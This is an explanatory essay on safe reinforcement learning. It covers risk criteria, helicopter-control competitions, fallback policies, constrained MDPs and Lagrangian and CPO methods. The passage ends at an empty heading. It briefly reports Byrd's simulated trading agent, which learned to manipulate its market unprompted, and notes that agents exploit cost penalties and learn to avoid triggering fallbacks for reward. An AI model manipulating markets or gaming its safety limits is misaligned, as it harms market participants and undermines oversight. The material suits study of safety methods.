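# Safe reinforcement learning: avoiding crashes and bankruptcy, and why subtler rule violations get through

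## Reinforcement learning and what counts as a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total score, without being given the right answers. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play video games, steer robots and trade shares. Those who work on safe reinforcement learning worry about the errors, and look for ways to let a program learn, and afterwards work, without crashing the helicopter it flies or emptying the account it trades from.

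### A robot that collects cans

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) explains the basic terms with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent is the learning program that makes the robot's decisions. Everything the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment, including the robot's own battery and gripper.

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, which here is just whether the battery is high or low, and chooses an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, drive back to base and recharge. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward for that step is −3.

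The effect of a search on the battery is random. If the battery is high when the search starts, it stays high with probability α and otherwise drops to low. If it is low, it stays low with probability β and otherwise runs out. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's world. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

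A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because of chance, the same policy can produce a good return on one run and a poor one on another. The usual aim is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probability.

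The agent starts without any of these numbers. It has to learn the results of its actions through exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best on current information. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action in a small fraction ε of steps and the apparently best action in the rest.

Whether a well-trained agent searches or recharges on a low battery depends on the risk of running flat. If a search brings two cans on average and a wait brings one, a search on a high battery takes it to low half the time, and γ is 0.9, then recharging is better when a search on a low battery has more than about a one-in-five risk of running flat. Below that, searching is better. At a risk of one in ten, the policy with the highest expected return searches on a low battery every time, and the robot runs flat about once in every twelve decisions. *Recycling Robot in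 Reinforcement Learning* (Farsang, 2020), an interactive version of the example, shows the same switch. With the basic settings the agent should recharge on a low battery, and with a transition probability of 0.9 it should search in both states.

The learning is working correctly here. The designer set the penalty for a rescue equal to the value of three cans, so the agent incurs that penalty whenever the extra cans are worth more. This is sensible for an office robot.

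### Why the best average can hide a disaster

It is less sensible when the bad outcome is one that nobody would accept. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned the field early on that expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions. Heger's example, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce, has three states and two policies, π and μ:

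| Policy | Expected return | Worst-case return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ, a reward of 2 that arrives one step later, is the same in all four entries. Choosing π over μ therefore gains one point on average and exposes the agent to a loss of 266. An agent that maximises expected return picks π, and would still pick it if the worst case were −10,000, provided the good outcomes improved enough to keep the average at 311. Heger's alternative, the minimax or worst-case criterion, ranks policies by their worst possible return and so picks μ.

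One reply relies on Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. On that view, Heger's example only shows a badly chosen reward. A designer who finds 44 unacceptable should have scored that outcome far lower, and the expected-return criterion would then have favoured μ. I think this reply is logically sound.

In practice, though, the designer has to choose an exact penalty for a disaster, and the can-collecting robot's best choice depends heavily on that number. If the risk of running flat is one in ten, raising the penalty from 3 to 7 is enough to make recharging the better choice. If the risk is one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed about 75. With any finite penalty, the agent will still take a risk that is small enough.

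The worst-case criterion can be too cautious because it gives full weight to severe events, however rare. By that standard, a helicopter should never take off, since a gust could always bring it down. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested Heger's learning algorithm in 2003, on a grid with a cliff and unpredictable movement, the algorithm was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

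Neither criterion protects an agent that is still learning. Teachers of the subject often use a simpler cliff, where the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which sends it back to the start. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the best actions will follow it. Here it finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. That path is best for an agent that never moves at random, but an agent that still explores by moving at random on one step in ten keeps falling off.

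An agent on a grid learns about a cliff by falling off it. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random always has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. Methods that estimate the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a company's bankruptcy, require the agent to visit such states repeatedly. They conclude in their survey that in a dangerous environment no agent can avoid every disaster without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

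Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, find the same gap in learning theory. Most formal guarantees concern regret, which measures how far the agent's results fall short of a good reference policy's. They require only that the average regret per step shrink to zero, and one fatal mistake disappears in that average. Instead of adding up results across steps, Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps.

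They then let the agent ask a mentor for help, and assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary learning methods can learn, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

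### What "safe" covers

García and Fernández gave the most common definition of safe reinforcement learning, which is learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divide the methods into two families. In one, the designer changes what the agent optimises, for instance by using the worst case, subtracting a measure of risk from the return, or adding a constraint. In the other, the designer keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that constrained MDPs, which limit the expected total of a separate cost signal, have since become the prevalent approach.

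The "and/or" in the definition covers very different guarantees. A crash in a simulator does no damage, so an engineer who trains an agent there may need only the finished policy to be safe. A robot that learns on real hardware has to be safe from its first move. An agent can also learn without accident under close supervision and then fail once the supervisor leaves. Kushwaha and colleagues require safety both during learning and afterwards. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling flexible bus routes, calls a new policy safe if it has at most a small, stated probability of performing worse than a set baseline. This guarantee is useful to a bus operator, but it doesn't rule out any particular accident.

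*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) says that even with simulation, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation.

Researchers also define "catastrophe" differently. Plaut and colleagues include any irreparable harm, such as serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing as well as vehicle crashes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues call an action catastrophic if a human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. By this standard, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes catastrophic actions as orders of magnitude worse than ordinary mistakes.

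The robot's flat battery is not a catastrophe under any of the three definitions, because a colleague can carry the robot back to its charger. The definitions mostly agree about crashes and insolvencies, and for those cases it is enough to define a catastrophe as an outcome that the designer has declared unacceptable and can describe in advance.

### Harm that nobody can define in code

Amodei and colleagues note that engineers can often rely on a hard-coded override, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures may be too long to write out.

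Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, wrote that a substantial literature deals with obvious catastrophes, like a crashed helicopter or a bankrupt trading account. Little of it deals with subtle misconduct that people have examples of but cannot define in code. Byrd's main case is the breach of a financial regulation. Many such rules refer to intent, require interpretation and lead to penalties only years after a breach. In Byrd's experiment, a simulated trading agent learned to manipulate its market although nobody had designed it to.

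How far, then, do methods built for crashes and bankruptcies carry over to violations of this kind, and what do researchers have to add where they fall short? The answer depends on the harm, and four questions, which largely follow Byrd's list of what the standard methods handle badly, help to place it:

1. Can a program recognise the harm from the current state? An altimeter reading is enough to show that a helicopter is about to hit the ground. No instrument shows whether a trader acted in good faith.
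2. Does the harm show at once? An agent learns from consequences that arrive while it is training. A fine that arrives three years later comes too late to change what it learned.
3. Is one action to blame, or only a sequence of acceptable ones? A filter that checks actions one at a time, with no memory, will pass every step of such a sequence. A designer can add the recent history to the state, as the Markov condition requires if that history matters, but somebody still has to say which histories are bad.
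4. Does the harm also destroy the task's reward? A crashed helicopter earns nothing more, so an agent that simply maximises return has some reason to avoid crashing, if not always enough. Where breaking a rule raises the return, a better learner will break it more reliably.

All four questions are easy to answer for the robot with the flat battery. The battery gauge shows the problem, the robot stops immediately, a single decision to search on a low battery caused the failure, and the penalty for the rescue is three points.

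## A hovering helicopter: learning without crashing

In the 2008 and 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competitions, research teams entered learning programs for a set of common tasks. One task was to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in the wind. The simulator, from Stanford University, reproduced the motion of an XCell Tempest, a radio-controlled model. The agent had to learn during the flights that counted towards its score. Unlike the can-collecting robot, a helicopter usually can't carry on after a bad mistake.

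A full flight lasts ten minutes. The agent sets four controls ten times a second, making 6,000 decisions, and after each one it loses points equal to the sum of the squared deviations from a perfect hover. A run consists of 1,000 flights in the same wind pattern. The pattern changes from run to run, and the agent has to work out which one it is in.

### What counted as a crash

The simulator ended a flight and recorded a crash as soon as the helicopter broke any one of four limits:

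- a speed above 5 metres per second along any axis
- a position more than 20 metres from the target
- a rotation faster than 4π radians per second, or two full turns, around any axis
- a tilt of more than π/6 radians, or 30 degrees, from the target orientation.

A real helicopter can fly safely at 5 metres per second, but the organisers wanted limits that a program could check at every step. These limits leave no doubt about whether a crash has happened. The agent doesn't need to remember the flight, because the current position, speed and rotation already reflect the combined effect of the many control movements that usually lead to a crash. Although a crash is detected immediately, the helicopter can be beyond saving some time before it crosses any of the limits.

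The organisers penalised a crash with the worst possible reward for all the remaining time, so crashing never scored better than flying on. An agent loses points at every step, so with a smaller penalty, one that flew badly might have scored better by crashing early.

It also means that one crash can decide a competition. A flight that crashes immediately loses about 10 million points, while a good flight in the 2009 winds lost about 216. The 2009 event had 20 runs, or 20,000 flights, and flying all of them well would have lost about 4.3 million points in total. One crash halfway through a flight can lose more than that, up to 5 million.

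### Policies prepared in advance

The team that won in 2008 trained its policies by neuroevolution. A program makes random changes to a neural network's weights, scores each version on a flight, and builds the next versions from the best ones. This takes tens of thousands of flights, while a run allowed only 1,000, and many of the early versions crash.

The team therefore did its trial and error before the competition. The organisers had released ten sample winds, all steady, and the team evolved a specialised policy for each. In every competition run, the agent first tried each policy for one flight, then used the best one for the other 990 flights. Every other entry lost at least a hundred times as many points.

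None of the ten policies crashed in any of the sample winds, so the ten trial flights were safe, although the policies hovered far worse in unfamiliar winds. This safety depended on the network's design, which human experts had worked out by hand. Simpler networks without a hidden layer often crashed in winds they had not trained in.

*Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) describes another evolutionary method for the 2008 event, which evolved policies during the competition flights themselves. It started from a baseline policy supplied with the competition software, which hovered poorly but never crashed, and allowed only very small changes from one version to the next. The entry kept pace with the eventual winner for about the first third of the testing, but it crashed three times and finished fourth. Taking small steps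 away from a safe policy reduces the risk in each trial but does not put an upper limit on it.

The 2008 winners had prepared ten policies, which were safe only in the winds the team had tested. In 2009 the organisers made the wind rise and fall during a flight. When the team tried its old method on the new sample winds, about one run in ten ended in a crash, because a policy evolved for one wind pattern could not cope with another.

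*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) also uses policies prepared in advance, this time for quadcopters (drones with four rotors), but replaces testing with proof. Engineers build a small library of controllers and prove that each one keeps the aircraft inside a set of safe states. The agent can only choose controllers from this library, so it can explore freely and every sequence of choices stays inside the set. The proof relies on the engineers' model of the aircraft, so a kind of wind they left out could still cause the sort of failure that the 2009 winds caused in the 2008 policies.

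### Learning a model from safe flights

An agent that picks from ten ready-made policies can't do better than the best of them. After the 2008 competition, the winning team tested a way to improve on them. The agent flies one cautious policy to collect data, fits a model of the helicopter to the data, and then evolves a new policy inside the model, where crashes do no damage.

The model consists of simple equations for acceleration. For the forward speed u it is

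u(t+1) − u(t) = C·u(t) + g + D + noise

where g is the pull of gravity along the helicopter's forward axis. The agent has to estimate C, which describes how the current speed affects the next one, and the constant D. It does so by linear regression, the ordinary method of fitting a straight line to data. Nothing in the equation mentions wind, but a steady wind pushes a hovering helicopter by a roughly constant amount, and D absorbs it.

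On 100 test winds, an agent that fitted its model to a single flight did worse than the ten prepared policies, because one flight was sometimes too noisy to give an accurate model. An agent that refitted the model after every flight did better than the prepared policies.

This method also did poorly in the changing winds of 2009. It treated the wind as constant, so it couldn't represent wind that rose and fell, and the team did not know what the organisers had changed. The agent never crashed in 80 practice runs, but it lost about 448 points per flight, against 216 for the prepared policies in the runs where they didn't crash.

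The team's 2009 entry combined both methods. At the start of each run, the agent

1. flew the two most reliable prepared policies once each,
2. fitted a model to the data from those two flights,
3. evolved three new policies in the model and flew each of them once, and
4. kept whichever of the five policies had scored best.

Informal tests suggested that a policy evolved in the model would still crash about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the team added a safeguard. At every decision, the agent checked whether the position, speed or rotation along any axis had moved outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. If so, it handed control to a fallback policy for the rest of the flight. Afterwards it discarded the policy that had triggered the switch and evolved a replacement. In the 80 practice runs, one helicopter was likely to crash, and the safeguard saved it.

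### The crash on the twentieth run

The entry was well ahead for 19 of the 20 competition runs. Its closest rival, an updated agent from the Madrid team, had lost 85 per cent more points. On the third flight of the twentieth run, the agent was trying out one of the policies it had evolved in the model when the helicopter entered a dangerous state. The agent detected this and switched to the fallback, which failed to steady the helicopter. The entry lost enough points in the crash to drop to second place.

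The team later found that the danger check had worked, detecting trouble well before a crash. The weak part was the fallback policy, which the team had evolved to hover as well as possible in still air. It had never crashed when it flew from the start, with the helicopter already steady and on target, but it had not been trained to take over a helicopter that another policy had partly lost control of.

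To test this explanation, the team changed only the fallback, replacing it with the competition's baseline policy. That policy was designed purely to avoid crashes, and the Madrid team had started from it in 2008. The hybrid crashed in 1 per cent of the later runs with the still-air fallback but in none of 300 with the baseline policy, when its total score roughly matched the winner's. The difference in score between the two versions was significant only at the 90 per cent level, since a few crashes account for nearly all of it.

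The still-air policy had been a reasonable choice given the evidence, because it hovered better than the baseline policy and seemed no more likely to crash. But the sample winds were misleadingly easy.

Even this penalty left some risks worth taking, as the smaller one did for the can-collecting robot. Suppose an agent loses 216 points per flight and crashes in one run in a hundred. With runs of 1,000 flights and the full 10-million-point penalty for each crash, it loses about 316,000 points per run on average. An agent that loses 448 points per flight and never crashes loses 448,000. The agent that crashes therefore has the better expected return, although the organisers had set the crash penalty as high as the scoring allowed. A designer who will not accept any crashes needs something besides a penalty, and a fallback policy is one candidate.

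### How much 300 clean runs prove

At a crash rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent, so the 2009 entry was only moderately unlucky.

If the repaired version still had a true crash rate of 1 per cent, it would get through 300 runs without a crash about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). By the usual 95 per cent standard, 300 clean runs therefore rule out only crash rates above about 1 per cent. A crash rate of 0.2 per cent would produce 300 clean runs more often than not, but would still mean a 4 per cent chance of a crash in the next 20-run competition.

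Even this is a little generous, because the 300 runs covered only 100 wind patterns, three times each. If crashes depend mostly on the wind, the runs are closer to 100 independent trials, and 100 trials without a crash only rule out crash rates above about 3 per cent. They also give no evidence about kinds of wind that the organisers never generated. The fallback that failed had also completed its practice runs, on ten wind patterns, without a crash.

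Ruling out rarer crashes takes far more testing. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, the team would have needed about 30,000 runs without a crash. Each run of 1,000 ten-minute flights takes about a week of flying time, so the full test would take more than 500 years and is feasible only in a simulator.

In both competitions, there was also a policy that never crashed in any of the winds. The team later built a harder version in which they varied the helicopter instead of the wind. They drew the 12 coefficients that govern its motion at random for each run, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. No single policy could fly all these helicopters safely, and one evolved on the standard helicopter often crashed on the others. So the team looked for a data-gathering policy that crashed as rarely as possible. They scored each candidate on several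 random helicopters and ran extra test flights for candidates that were hard to rank. This lowered the risk of the first flight but did not eliminate it.

### Real helicopters and human pilots

The first flight matters even more on a real helicopter. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) used a Yamaha R-50, which was 3.6 metres long and cost about $70,000. A human pilot flew it for several minutes, and the researchers fitted a model to 339 seconds of the recording and tested it on another 140. They worried that real flight might be less predictable than the model implied, so they checked that the helicopter rarely strayed outside the model's error bars.

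All the trial and error then took place inside the model. The researchers used an algorithm called PEGASUS, which draws its random numbers in advance and reuses them for every policy. This tests each policy under the same disturbances, so none can score higher just because its conditions were easier. The researchers scored each policy on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds.

Their crash penalty was −50,000. The model predicted each step from the moments in the pilot's recording that most resembled the current one. If the calculation failed for lack of usable data, the researchers counted it as a crash and ended the simulated flight. This penalised the policy for entering situations the model didn't have the data to predict, whether or not a real helicopter would have crashed there. The precaution is sensible, since a policy that looks good in such situations may look good only because the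 model is wrong.

On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable, and it hovered more steadily than a Yamaha-licensed pilot. With some retraining, it also flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter contest. An earlier learned controller for the same helicopter had flown well in simulation but failed on the real machine.

*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) works out when this kind of procedure is certain to succeed. At the time, the standard theoretical approach to exploration was the E³ algorithm, which deliberately sends the agent to unfamiliar states until its model is accurate everywhere it can reach. For a helicopter, some of those states end in a crash. Abbeel and Ng proposed starting from a teacher's demonstration instead, and never flying a policy just to gather information. The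 agent fits a model to the teacher's flights, finds the best policy according to the model, and flies it. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the agent stops. If not, it adds the new flight to its data and repeats the process.

The proof relies on the fact that a model only has to be accurate where a policy actually goes. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are off by at most ε on some set of states and actions, and that a policy stays within this set for a whole flight of H steps with probability at least 1 − η. Then the model's estimate of that policy's expected return is off by at most

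H²·ε·R + η·H·R

where R is the largest reward for a single step. With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate along the teacher's usual route, so it gives the teacher's policy about the right score. The agent's chosen policy scores at least as well in the model. If it then does clearly worse in the air, the model must be wrong somewhere along the new route, and the disappointing flight supplies data from exactly there. The model can be wrong in this way only a limited number of times before it is accurate everywhere that matters.

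The theorem limits how many flights fall short, but not how badly they go. It doesn't rule out a crash, which would be very informative. To judge that risk, Abbeel and Ng relied on experience. They had flown dozens of policies, each the best available attempt at the task and none designed to jerk the helicopter about. Their first crash happened when a human pilot who was exploring the machine's limits pushed the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

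A year later, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) used the method to teach a real XCell Tempest helicopter to flip, roll and fly steep circles with its nose or tail pointing to the centre. The number of demonstrations in the proof grows with the cube of the number of states and the fifth power of the flight's length, but in practice five minutes of data were enough for the flips and rolls, and no manoeuvre took more than three rounds. Besides using the pilot's demonstrations to learn how the helicopter moves, the researchers tried to learn the reward from them, by searching for weights that would make the agent fly as the pilot did. Many of the weights that came up during the search produced policies that were unsafe to fly, so the researchers had to judge which policies were safe and adjust the weights by hand.

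### Fallbacks with a guarantee

The 2009 agent checked whether the helicopter was in a dangerous state. It would have been better to check whether the fallback could still rescue it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) bases its method on this second check. The method starts with a small region around a steady state, such as a hover, where a simple controller provably keeps the aircraft safe. A state counts as recoverable if the fallback can fly the aircraft from there to the small region within a set time without breaking a safety limit. The agent may take any action that keeps the aircraft in a recoverable state.

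A poor fallback makes this set small and leaves the agent little room. Hand-designed fallbacks usually cover only a small part of what is possible, so Yun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train theirs to get back safely and as fast as possible. The still-air policy of 2009 had no such training. In tests that included a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables, Yun and colleagues' agents never broke a safety limit and outscored every other method compared. However, computing where the fallback would take the aircraft requires knowing the dynamics exactly, with no randomness, so the method can't be used for a helicopter in an unknown wind.

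Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow for unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model as it goes and measures harm with a cost signal separate from the reward, which must stay within a limit d. Before each action the agent checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q < d

Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to the fallback, with an extra margin added wherever the model is unsure. If the total reaches d, the fallback acts instead. The agent also practises inside its model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would have stepped in, and the agent receives only a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever doing so brings more reward.

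Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. This is a much stronger result than the 2009 team had, but it assumes that the agent starts with a fallback that is safe under every model of the world still considered plausible, and that the true dynamics are among those models. The 2009 team had believed something similar about its still-air policy. The limit applies only to expected cost, so a rare crash can still happen.

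In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption but use it differently. Their agent draws many possible models of the world and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit in all of them. On two simulated balancing tasks, this kept the agent within the limit throughout learning, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled racing car, which made 60 decisions a second as it drove around a stack of tyres. The cost was the energy lost in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. However, it began with a set of recorded drives, and the method requires somebody to return the car to the start after every attempt.

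The proof by Vignola and colleagues requires two things that don't come from the agent's own experience: a starting model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe in every world within that limit. The 2009 helicopter team could not have supplied the error limit, because the organisers kept the details of the wind secret until the competition ended.

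## Simulated robots: a limit on expected harm

Unlike a crashed helicopter, a robot that brushes against a vase can carry on, and its designer may be willing to accept a little harm of that kind. In a constrained MDP, as in the SOOPER algorithm, the agent may cause some harm as long as the expected total stays within a limit. Researchers have studied such problems largely on simulated robots, many of them from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test problems for agents that must respect safety limits while they learn.

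### Robots among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes three robots. Point slides on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels that it drives independently. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as steer. In the Goal task, a robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives. In Button, it must press whichever button is highlighted, and in Push, it must move a box to a target.

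The robots sense their own motion with instruments such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and their surroundings with a simulated lidar. Unlike the real laser device, the simulated lidar has a separate channel for each kind of object, so a robot never has to work out whether the thing ahead is a goal or a hazard. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, and the simulator changes the layout before each one so that an agent can't memorise a safe route.

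Five kinds of object can add cost:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter
- vases, which it should not touch or move
- pillars, which it should not touch
- gremlins, which move about and which it has to avoid
- buttons other than the highlighted one.

At every step the simulator checks the positions of these objects and adds a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe, so a program can detect harm on the step where it happens. Crashes in the helicopter simulator were just as easy to detect. Unlike a crash, however, this kind of harm can help the robot do its task, because a hazard is only a mark on the floor and driving straight through it gets the robot to the goal sooner.

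Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so an agent may act unsafely in 25 of the 1,000 steps in an average episode. No single step breaks this limit. A single unsafe step also isn't a catastrophe in the sense of Saunders and colleagues, because the designer has decided in advance to accept some unsafe steps.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Written out, the agent's problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

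where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the cost limit. Theorists usually discount later costs just as they discount later rewards, while the Safety Gym experiments simply add them up. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that a designer who knows how much harm is acceptable still can't tell, before training, which penalty will produce that amount. Achiam, Held and colleagues ran into this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) with a simulated four-legged "ant", which was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the ant spent a great many steps outside the zone. With a penalty of 5, it stayed safe but never learned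 to earn any reward.

The can-collecting robot's designer had the same difficulty. In a constrained MDP, the designer could instead allow one rescue a week and let the learning algorithm set the penalty. The limit also defines when the robot is safe enough, since the agent gains nothing by reducing rescues further once it is below the limit.

Critics reply that somebody still has to define the cost, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions can be wrong, and suggest that an agent could learn them from human data. They also argue that "do not strike a human" is worth stating separately because it applies whatever the robot is building. That is a good reason to keep cost and reward separate, but it doesn't help a designer who can't say what the cost should count.

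A computer can find the exact answer to a small problem with known transition probabilities. Kushwaha and colleagues explain the standard method, which describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. A walking robot has far too many states for this method, and its agent isn't given the transition probabilities.

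### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The usual approach for larger problems is the Lagrangian method. It combines return and cost in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that can't be negative. Suppose the agent chooses π to make L as large as possible, and an opponent then chooses λ to make it as small as possible. If the policy's expected cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the cost is below the limit, the opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves just the expected return. The agent's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the limit.

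While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant and makes no difference to the agent. What remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is r − λc, the original reward minus λ times the cost. So the program can train the agent on this reward with any standard algorithm, and after each batch of episodes update λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the measured cost is above the limit, λ goes up and unsafe steps become more expensive. If it is below, λ comes down. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint.

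Suppose an agent has two policies. The fast one earns a return of 10 at a cost of 40, the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 25. If the agent picks one policy with equal probability for each episode, its expected return is 8 and its expected cost is 25. No other mixture within the limit earns more. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise in this way.

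The two policies are equally attractive when

10 − 40λ = 6 − 10λ

which gives λ = 4/30, or about 0.133. At that price the best achievable value of L is 8, the same as the return of the mixture. The theory of constrained MDPs leads one to expect this match, which mathematicians call strong duality.

A fixed penalty can't replace the limit, even if the designer guesses the right number. If the penalty is below 4/30, the agent always chooses the fast policy and breaks the limit, and if it is above 4/30, the agent always chooses the slow policy and gives up 2 points of return. At exactly 4/30, all mixtures of the two policies score the same, so the agent may still choose the fast policy in every episode.

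Adjusting λ creates a different problem, because the agent can keep switching between policies. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.01, and the agent switches at once to whichever policy is better at the current λ. The agent begins with the fast policy, whose cost is 15 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.15. The agent then switches to the slow policy, whose cost is 15 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0 and the cycle repeats forever. With an α of 0.001, λ swings less, but the agent spends its first nine updates on the fast policy and then still switches at every update.

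Real agents change more gradually, and their swings come mostly from delay. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, an ant trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the harm limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its harm rose sharply before λ could catch up. Starting λ at 1,000, a very high value, kept the simple point robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

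Engineers have long dealt with this kind of problem in thermostats and autopilots. The basic rule only adds up past errors, while a PID controller also responds to the size of the current error and how quickly it is changing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, that a PID version of the Lagrangian method spent less of its training far above the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the basic and PID rules are special cases of this controller.

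A single λ weights harm equally in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a neural network to set a separate λ for each state. This can make the oscillation worse, because a network that generalises from one state to its neighbours may penalise safe states near a hazard too heavily. The method therefore adds a penalty term that responds immediately, whereas λ takes time to build up.

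### Limiting the size of each update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training, not just the last one, to stay near the limit. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes a new λ for each update instead of carrying over the previous one. It also keeps each change to the policy small enough for its estimates to remain reliable.

The difficulty is that the agent has to judge what a new policy will cost before running it, using only data from the current policy. CPO relies on the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action a once in state s and then goes back to its current policy. The estimated cost of the new policy is

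J_C(current) + average of A_C / (1 − γ)

where the average covers the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. The estimate is good for a similar policy because both visit nearly the same states. It can be badly wrong for a very different policy, which may lead the robot to places where the agent has no data.

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return, subject to two conditions. Its estimated cost must be at most d, and its average distance from the current policy must be at most δ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true expected cost of the resulting policy is then at most

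d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

The bound becomes very loose when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If the cost at each step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound adds no information unless ε is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would never exceed the limit, but its steps would often be too small to be practical.

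The guarantee covers only the expected cost of the next policy, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. It also assumes that the program solves each update exactly, but the working version uses straight-line approximations of return and cost, estimated from samples. As a precaution, the program shrinks a proposed step until the sampled estimates meet the conditions. If no permitted step would bring the policy back under the limit, the program ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. In most of the experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. On their circle-running and apple-gathering tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected.

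### What an average allows

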